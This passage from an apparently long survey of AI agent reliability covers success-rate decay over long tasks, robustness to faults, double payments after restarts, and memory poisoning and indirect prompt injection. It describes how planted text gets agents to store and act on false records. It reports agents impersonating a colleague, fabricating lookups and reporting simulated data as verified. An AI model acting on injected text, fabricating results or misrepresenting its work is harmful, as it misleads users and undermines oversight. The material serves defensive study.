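Duplicate errors also show that a rising failure rate is hard to interpret. They rose from 0.19% of steps before step 200 to 1.1% after it, but much of the increase came from later steps being harder. The model was no worse later in the run at spotting a code it had last seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. It failed on codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which can only occur late in a run, and it wrongly flagged new codes as old after it had seen many codes.

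### Do agents have a half-life?

Most real tasks do not divide into equal steps, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), is the length of the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This figure depends on the harness as well as the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness.

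Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If it is constant for every minute of human time, success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

where h is the 50% horizon. This is the basic formula again, with minutes in place of steps. An agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task squares its chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's.

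Under the model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should be about 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model's curve also fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one fewer parameter. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering.

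Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would succeed on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but their success rate was still above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the human data combined people of different ability, which could produce the same effect.

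In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The reason was an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant when k = 1, rises when k is above 1, and falls when k is below 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Newer models had a longer time scale but a similar k.

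The choice of k makes little difference near the 50% horizon and a large one away from it. If three agents have the same 50% horizon, their predicted success rates are:

| Task length | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

For an agent with a one-hour horizon, the 99% horizon would be 52 seconds with a constant rate and 3 seconds with k = 0.6. With the human value of k it would be 0.04 seconds, an absurd result which suggests that the curve should not be extrapolated that far. METR's own type of curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows the 99% horizons, even though much useful work requires that reliability.

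### Evidence that success falls faster

By contrast, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, report a rising hazard. They ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take a human from under five minutes to over two hours. Average success fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones and 51% on long ones. They argue that this decline is faster than geometric (pᵀ). Qwen3 30B, for example, solved 75.8% of short tasks. If a long task is four short ones in a row, the model should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of long tasks, but it solved 22%.

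The comparison depends heavily on the multiple of four. The long tasks take a person at least 30 minutes and the short ones at most five, so by human time the multiple should be six or more. With a multiple of six, the prediction drops to 19% and the model does slightly better than predicted. The average over all ten models also fell more slowly than predicted, even with a multiple of four, and did not fall at all between long and very long tasks (52%).

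The time a task takes people was a poor guide to how much work it took the agents. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take people just as long needed 15 to 25. With partial credit, the agents' scores fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks.

Khanal and colleagues also found that one model, GLM-4.5 Air, ended 1% of short runs and 25% of very long runs before completing the first subtask. They read this as a sign that errors lead to more errors. But failures this early could equally mean that the longer tasks were harder from the start.

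*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used synthetic tasks with a controlled number of steps, so task length did not have to be measured in human time. Across nine older models and four kinds of task, a geometric curve fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success could fall abruptly. One task required the agent to follow a hidden chain by inspecting each link in turn. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in every run of four steps, 87% of runs of eight, and 13% of runs of sixteen. A geometric curve through the eight-step result would give 76% at sixteen.

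Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. This decline is what one would expect if errors persist, but the averages include steps taken after an error, so they are not hazard rates. Shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks got longer, which suggests that these agents needed the record of their earlier work.

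The paper's projections for real benchmarks deserve less weight. Mittal reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The higher figure could come from averaging separate projections for strong and weak models, since the strong models would account for nearly all the successes.

### Why a curve across tasks cannot settle it

That kind of averaging also undermines the Weibull argument. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are hard and carry a constant 5% risk of failure per minute, while the other half are easy and carry a constant 0.5% risk.

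| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall | Apparent risk per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |
| 50 minutes | 8% | 78% | 43% | 0.9% |
| 100 minutes | 0.6% | 61% | 31% | 0.5% |

The agent fails almost all the long, hard tasks, so its successes on long tasks come almost entirely from easy ones. An analyst who saw only the overall success rates would therefore wrongly conclude that the risk of failure falls by four-fifths as a task goes on. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

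In November 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved the footnote's claim. Neither the Weibull curve nor METR's curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a risk that rises within each task. If tasks vary enough in difficulty, rising, constant and falling risks can all produce the same declining Weibull fit. A k of 0.6 across tasks is therefore compatible with agents that become more error-prone as they work.

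An agent's chance of success varies widely between tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite a test of customer-service agents for shops in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts but completed only 25% of tasks eight times out of eight. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, it would have completed only 2% of them eight times in a row.

Repeated runs can help distinguish between the explanations. If risk is constant, two 50-minute runs of the same task expose the agent to the same total risk as one 100-minute run. In the example above, the chance that both 50-minute runs succeed is 31%, the same as the success rate at 100 minutes. The long run would succeed less often than the pair of short runs if risk rose within a task, and more often if risk fell.

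Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and found no evidence that risk declines within tasks, but found signs that it rises for the strongest models. In METR's older data, all five of the strongest models showed these signs when the comparison used runs made at different times. In the newer data, three of five did, but the signs disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, so the evidence for a rise is not strong.

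The method also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Each 24-step chain was identical to the first half of a 48-step chain. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when asked for 24 steps, but in only 573 when asked for 48.

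The effect appeared in all four experiments and was larger in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, which Zhao tested at 48 and 96 steps. Much of it came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens (words or parts of words). Reasoning therefore did not protect this model from the effect of longer tasks, even though it had protected a model from its own past errors in the running-total task.

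The risk of error rose within these runs. In the first experiment, the model completed all 48 steps about 50 percentage points less often than it would have if the risk had stayed constant at the level estimated from its first 24 steps. When Zhao later gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. This is good evidence that errors compound on one kind of arithmetic, but METR's software tasks may not behave the same way. To find out, evaluators would have to use tasks that begin alike but differ in length, and record whether runs are still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

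### How long the horizons are now

Horizons are growing fast regardless of the disagreement over hazard rates, so whatever compounding of errors takes place has not stopped agents from completing much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's figures for November 2026. Public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months METR reported in 2025.

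The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.

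Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This is another reason not to read a hazard rate per human minute as a fact about how agents fail.

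Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs the horizon for a high success rate, such as 99%, rather than the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon is hard to calculate because it depends on how the hazard rate changes during a task. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and a constant hazard rate should succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to 23 minutes. If the hazard rate instead falls over time, with a Weibull shape parameter of k = 0.6, the limit would be about 84 seconds.

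## Robustness to ordinary faults, and recovery from them

Some of the errors that compound over a run start outside the model, even when no attacker is involved. A website times out, a database returns dates in a new format, or a user words a familiar request differently. A robust agent still does its job, or at least fails without making matters worse.

### The classical definition

Let f be a trained classifier, x an input and y its correct label. The classifier is robust at x if

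f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is a change to the input, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size the tester allows. For a photograph, ε might limit how much the brightness of each pixel can change. Changes to text have no obvious size, so testers usually allow a set of edits that preserve the meaning, such as typing errors and paraphrases. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right under every allowed change.

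A second version of the definition changes the population instead of the single input. If 𝒬 is the set of populations the model might meet in use, its robustness is its lowest accuracy on any of them:

min over Q in 𝒬 of Pr(f(x) = y), with (x, y) drawn from Q.

A bank that trained its loan model on city customers might include rural customers in 𝒬.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents and lists four things an agent's behaviour should withstand: attacks, infrastructure failures, changes in the operating environment, and differently worded instructions. The "every δ" in the classical definition suits attacks, because an attacker looks for the most harmful change. Ordinary faults are not selected for the harm they do, so the average loss they cause matters as well as the worst case.

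### What changes over a run

A disturbance can occur at any step of a run, and its size is a poor guide to its effect. In a run with 50 tool calls, a single timeout can occur in 50 places and a pair of timeouts in 1,225. If the hiring assistant's request to open a CV times out, it can retry, but if its request to send a rejection times out, the email may already have gone, in which case retrying would send a second rejection.

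A fault can also keep causing errors after it occurs. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps using a database's old column names in its queries after someone has renamed the columns, because it never checks the database's structure again.

Nor is there a single correct output to compare with. The assistant could read eleven applications in any order and still screen them properly, so a definition for runs has to test results and rules instead of an exact sequence of actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, specify a task by a goal, a set of rules that must hold along the way, the actions the agent may take, and a budget. A run is a proper completion if it reaches the goal while keeping to the rules and the permitted actions. Robustness to a kind of disturbance D can then be written as

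R = Pr(proper completion with D) / Pr(proper completion without D).

An agent that makes an error at step 10 and corrects it by step 15 can still complete the task properly, so recovery raises R. How much it helps depends on whether it happens before the damage is permanent. Wang, Wen and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical agent that has a 3% chance of making an error at each step. Each uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Without any repair, the agent completes 100 steps without an irreversible failure about 10% of the time. With a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, it does so about 60% of the time, because it fixes five errors in six before they become permanent.

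Robustness is easy to confuse with accuracy, consistency and safety. The hiring assistant's accuracy is how often it screens applications correctly under normal conditions. Its robustness is how much of that accuracy it keeps when the application folder is slow or the CVs arrive in a new format. An agent that is right 40% of the time in both good and bad conditions therefore has R = 1, but few people would want to use it. Consistency is whether the assistant reaches the same decision when it gets the same application again. Safety is about how much harm its failures do, and leaving an application unread does less harm than emailing someone's medical notes to a stranger.

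In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) add that a claim of reliability means little without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence. That evidence may no longer hold once the developer changes the model, a prompt or a tool.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve metrics for them. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

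| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency over repeated runs | Success or failure; mix of actions; order of actions; cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept under tool faults; under changed data formats; under reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken; mildness of the violations that occur |

The predictability metrics compare the agent's stated confidence with its results. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent reported higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score combines the two and is calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that is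 harmless 99% of the time and catastrophic 1% would still get a high average score.

They tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, in which an agent deals with a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because another team had found errors in the rest.

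Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, with typing errors and abbreviations. They varied the environment by renaming data fields and changing formats, such as writing a departure time of 14:00:00 as 2:00 PM. They also made tool calls fail with probability 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections.

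This last test was milder than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before the agent sees a fault. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so the agent has to handle a fault in only about 2% of all calls. In a run of ten calls, it would see no faults about 81% of the time.

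Nearly all the models scored close to 1 on tool faults and changed formats. The tool-fault scores are weak evidence that agents cope well with such faults, because the test was mild. Models scored lower on reworded instructions, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a completely different search.

Consistency was uniformly low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Calibration improved in newer models. Discrimination, which measures how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it got right from those it got wrong, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and even on τ-bench it was no better than chance for most models. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

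Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Princeton's page *Agent: GPT-5.5* reports that this newer model scored 0.95 and 0.97 for robustness on the two benchmarks, but 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, so agents with normal settings may be even less consistent.

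### Should consistent failure count as reliable?

For a task on which an agent succeeds with probability p, the score for consistency of outcome is (2p − 1)². At p = 0.5 the score is 0, because the next run is equally likely to succeed or fail. It is 0.64 at both p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, and an agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1.

With only five runs per task, the measured score is also too high by an average of 4p(1 − p)/5. An agent that succeeds half the time (p = 0.5) would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

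Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency independent of accuracy. They argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails at random. This is true if somebody knows which tasks those are. If the hiring assistant misread every scanned CV, the company could give the scanned ones to a person. But a consistency score doesn't identify the failed tasks, and it can rise because an agent has got worse. Some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions than on its easy ones, probably because they kept failing the harder ones.

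Three imaginary agents show what the score leaves out:

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency | Tasks passed five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 6 tasks in 10, always fails the other 4 | 60% | 1.00 | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 0.04 | 8% |
| Always fails | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |

A high consistency score is therefore no reason to trust an agent unless its accuracy is also high. The last column is more useful to someone who needs dependable work, because an agent scores well on it only by succeeding every time.

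### Results on newer models

Newer models still give different results when they repeat the same task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that outcomes varied on 18% of them for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent. The average score hardly changed, because better and worse runs cancelled out.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) compares models over five runs per task on software work in unfamiliar code. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra, so a user who can check several attempts and keep the best one would do better with Opus. Opus also does slightly better on a single attempt at a random task, since 26.6% of its runs earned full marks, compared with 23.4% of Astra's. Astra's consistency mainly benefits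 someone who gives it the same work repeatedly.

Harsher tests also show that agents are still far from robust. *AgentPerturb* (2026) took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks and paired each task with 12 disturbed versions. Ten leading models lost an average of 21.8% of their normal score on the first benchmark and 26.4% on the second. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both normally scored 64.0 on the first benchmark, but Qwen lost almost three times as much.

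*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports an even larger drop. When the researchers added hazards to the environment, the five strongest models fell from 92.9% to 46.3%. The five weakest fell only 24.5 points, but they started from lower scores. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on the clean tasks and first on the hazardous ones, so a ranking based only on clean tasks can mislead a buyer.

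Retrying did not make up the loss. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the clean tasks in one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous versions even when given four. Most of the loss came from tasks the models no longer solved at all, rather than tasks they solved only some of the time.

### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Scores like these measure how much harm a fault does, but not how it leads to a failure. To trace that, Wang, Wen and colleagues used a distinction from classical computer engineering. A fault is a cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure occurs when the system visibly does not do what it was meant to do.

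Their opening example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking for Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex. For its remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still renamed. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and both were harmful.

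The main study covered 95 other failed runs from six multi-agent systems, nearly all of them from a public collection called Who&When. In the Who&When runs, the fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and most of the run then passed before the failure became visible. Across all 95 runs, the most common faults were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and fabrications (26%), such as falsely claiming to have looked something up.

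In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents did respond to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but no response fully removed the wrong state. Typically the agent chose a new action but kept the false belief that had led to the old one.

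The sample contains only failed runs, so these figures don't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. A run in which an agent noticed and fixed its mistake would probably have succeeded and been left out.

Anthropic's Claude, a language model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one and filling in 38 fields. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared its answers with human labels for the step that decided each failure in 88 Who&When runs. Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of the human label in 52 runs (59%) and later than the label in only 11. The researchers checked those 11 by hand. A fault can enter before the decisive step, so an earlier start does not necessarily contradict the label. But no person has checked a sample of the records, so the findings on ignored evidence depend on Claude's reading alone.

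Independently of the annotation, a text search of the full Who&When collection showed that 26 of 58 runs by one system had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### Checkpoints and compensation

The obvious way to fix a wrong state is to restore an earlier one from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the agent's context and of the files or programs it controls. Restoring a checkpoint discards all later changes to them.

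Wang, Wen and colleagues judged from the logs that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so they expected the restored agent to repeat it. In the other four, the error had already spread beyond the agent's own state. A restored model might sample a better plan the second time, though, and only reruns like the reset test could show how often.

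The sample probably also makes restoring look more useful than it would be in real work, because the runs were questions and programming tasks in sandboxes, where the agents had no lasting effect on outside systems. In the chat example, restoring the agent's context would not have undone the renaming of the account.

When an action has already taken effect elsewhere, the agent or its operator can try compensation, a further action that offsets the first, such as refunding a wrong charge. If the hiring assistant rejects the wrong applicant, it can send a correction, but by then she may have accepted another job. Compensation can also fail, for instance if the refund service is down.

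### Paying twice after a restart

Restoring a checkpoint can cause new harm. Suppose the hiring assistant also reimburses applicants' travel costs. It saves a checkpoint, pays an applicant €80, and crashes before it records the payment. After the restart, its records show the €80 as still owed, so it pays again. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 security study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated such a double payment.

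Ordinary software prevents this with an idempotency key, a label attached to each request. If the payment service has already handled a request with the same key, it doesn't pay again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a key calculated from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window.

This works less well when a language model rewrites the request after a restart. If it enters "train fare" the first time and "travel costs" the second, the changed wording produces a different key. A retry in a later time window would also get a new key. It is safer for the harness to build the key from something that will not change, such as the applicant's claim number.

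If a service doesn't accept keys, the agent can check whether its first request went through before trying again. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), leading models instructed to act exactly once did this well. When the action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, they repeated it in 0.5% of episodes, compared with 18% for weaker models.

But checking fails if the first request is still in transit, because there is nothing to find yet. Wang, Wen and colleagues report in the same work that leading models duplicated actions in 56–74% of episodes when a request was still in transit or the network delivered it twice. Software that silently retried requests cut the share of episodes in which the action took effect exactly once from 72% to 50%. Even a checker that could see requests in transit reached only 87% without keys, compared with 99% when a program attached a key to every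 action.

Other designs keep a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint, so that a restored agent receives the recorded result of a payment instead of paying again. A harness can also hold outgoing messages and payments in an outbox until it has checked them. Delaying the hiring assistant's rejection emails by a few hours would do little harm and make many mistakes reversible.

### Independent checks

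Checkpoints don't detect errors, so a person or another part of the system still has to. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that a separate checker reading the evidence the agents had not used could have caught the problem in 70 of the 95 runs. Setting the task's goal and limits at the start could have caught it in 64, and comparing the agent's beliefs with the actual environment in 41. They did not rerun the agents with any of these controls.

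A second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The chance that both miss an error is

Pr(first misses) × Pr(second misses, given that the first did).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, together they miss 1%. If they rely on the same outdated web page, together they may miss nearly 10%. A program that looks in the outbox is therefore a better check on whether an email was sent than two copies of a model reading the same transcript.

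A study of payment approval that Wang, Wen and colleagues cite compared two ways of combining the decisions of several checkers. At the same level of safety, counting the independent sources behind the checkers' approvals blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%.

### True memories that change unrelated actions

A true record can mislead an agent even when every tool works, as with the earlier note about driving licences. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that remember a user's personal preferences and apply them to work where they don't belong. In one example, the user likes to skim novels. When the agent later merges a large product catalogue, it sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

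They built 105 scenarios in seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. Each scenario has a tool with settings that matter for the task, and five or six memories about the user's private life that reflect one trait, such as impatience or thrift. A matching set of neutral memories describes everyday events that reveal no such trait.

The researchers ran each scenario with no memories, with neutral ones and with biased ones, five times each. They counted the share of critical settings that moved from their no-memory value to a worse one. If this share is rₙ with neutral memories and r_b with biased ones, the drift is

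Δ = r_b − rₙ.

This is close to the reset test, with the neutral memories serving as a clean state of the same length.

Across eight models, biased memories worsened 38–83% of the critical settings, while neutral memories worsened 5–12%. The effect persisted with three widely used memory systems, which often stored a preference without its personal context. A preference for skimming novels, for example, could become a general instruction to be quick.

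Some of the drift came from shared vocabulary, such as the word "quick" appearing in both a memory about a "quick" read and the name of a setting. To test this, the researchers swapped in biased memories from other scenarios that shared no such words. Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of its original drift, and GPT-5.4 showed 41%.

These rates come from a worst-case test in which an automated process rewrote each scenario up to four times to maximize drift in GPT-5.2, so they don't show how often ordinary users' memories cause such errors. Real tools can be vulnerable, though. A scan of 6,062 public tools flagged 608 as having the risky kind of setting. The researchers then tried to induce drift in samples of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones.

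Neither of the two remedies tested was adequate. Telling GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones reduced the rate of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, still far above its neutral rate of 7%. The other remedy used a separate model to filter out irrelevant memories before the agent saw them. It removed every biased memory from the 105 scenarios, where private life and work never overlap. On 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it kept only 61.0% of the relevant ones and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. In one case, the user's adherence to Peter Singer's ethics was relevant to planning meals because it implies a vegetarian diet, but a filter that looks for an obvious connection to food would discard that memory.

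## Robustness to hostile text stored in memory

Ordinary faults occur at random, but an attacker looks for the input that does the most damage. In classical machine learning, this input is called an adversarial example. It adds a small change δ to a normal input x, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so that the model's output f(x + δ) differs from the correct output y. For example, a forger might alter a few pixels in the scan of a cheque so that a bank's software reads €100 as €700. This causes one wrong output, and the forger has to start again with the next cheque.

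Agents are exposed to prompt injection, in which text gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Syed and colleagues explain that models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text in their context. In the indirect form, the attacker places the text in a web page, email or file that the agent will read while working, instead of sending it to the agent directly.

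Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store a false record that affects later sessions. Suppose a reference letter sent to the hiring assistant falsely states that the company no longer checks references for candidates from a certain recruitment agency. The assistant writes "Skip reference checks for agency candidates" to its memory file. Every later candidate from the agency then benefits, without the letter's author doing anything more. In the file, the new line looks just like "Manager prefers local candidates", which reflects something the manager really said.

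A false record can also spread to other entries in memory. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile text at the start of a series of tasks and tracked it in five memory systems. In 18–40% of the cases where a later session retrieved the false content, depending on the system, at least some of it came from entries written or altered after the original. An agent that acts on a false record may save an account of what it did, which then looks like a precedent.

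### Write, retrieve, use

An attack through memory succeeds only if the agent writes the false record (W), retrieves it in a later session (R) and acts on it (U). The chance of all three is

Pr(W, R, U) = Pr(W) × Pr(R | W) × Pr(U | W, R).

Multiplying the rates for each stage gives the end-to-end rate even if the stages are not independent, as long as each rate counts only the cases that passed the stage before. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, followed 100 attacks on agents running GPT-5.4, each with a later request on a related subject. The false record entered memory in 81 cases, the system retrieved it in 73 of those, and the agent acted on it in 63 of those. The end-to-end rate is therefore 81.0% × 90.1% × 86.3% = 63.0%. The paper's separate tests of the three stages gave 97%, 98% and 83%, and multiplying those would overestimate the end-to-end rate at 79%.

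A high rate at one stage can also mislead. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on every false record the system retrieved, but it had stored only 3 out of 100, so its end-to-end rate was 3%.

### Rates across models

The full write test used 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with an attacker's goal. In 500 pairs, the attacker wanted to influence what an assistant says, such as making it favour a brand. In the other 200, the attacker wanted to influence what an agent does, such as making it send files to an outsider. The researchers compared two memory designs. In one, the model itself decides what to store. In the other, a separate manager model decides what to keep after reading the user's question and the assistant's answer, but not the document.

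Some models rarely wrote false records to memory, so the researchers inserted them directly to test the later stages on equal terms. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among six models, except for the full chain, where it covers five.

| Stage | Goals about speech | Goals about actions |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the model itself | 64.2–99.8% | 6.5–97.0% |
| Written by a separate manager | 13.6–86.4% | 5.5–82.5% |
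| Retrieved for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 3–8% | 13–18% |
| Used once retrieved, related request | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| Used once retrieved, unrelated request | 0–6% | 6–17% |
| Full chain, related request | 41–74% | 3–66% |
| Full chain, unrelated request | 0–1% | 0–5% |

False records did most of their harm when they looked like useful background for the task. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a model can then follow the record while appearing to do what the user asked. Even accurate, harmless memories can distort tool calls in this way, as the previous section described.

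The models differed most at the writing stage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant. In the tests of speech, it openly refused in 42% of the cases where it stored nothing, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models usually ignored the hostile text without telling the user. The harness mattered too, since GPT-5.5 stored fewer false records when the researchers presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini.

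Twenty-four of the 25 attacks tried on live products worked on both ChatGPT and Claude. The 25 were chosen from attacks that had already worked in earlier tests, so the result confirms that real products have the weakness but does not measure how often attacks succeed.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, show that the success of an attack depends heavily on the harness. They ran 3,240 attacks on two open agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, using the same model in both. OpenClaw stored the false record in 34% of cases and acted on 17% of the records it stored. Hermes stored it in 67% of cases and acted on 65%. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% against OpenClaw and 43% against Hermes. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent searches it, whereas Hermes stores information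 more freely and loads its memory into every session. These features of Hermes also make an agent more useful on long projects.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of harness, memory system and model. A false record persisted in 84.2% of cases, and 59.6% of those cases, or 50.3% of the total, ended in the intended harm.

### Have newer models solved the problem?

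Developers have since trained models to resist injection much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. OpenAI also trained the model against the kind of automated attacker used in this test, so unfamiliar attacks may succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that such figures count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

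Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection. Software around the model also helps. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists a success rate for attacks on a browser agent of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

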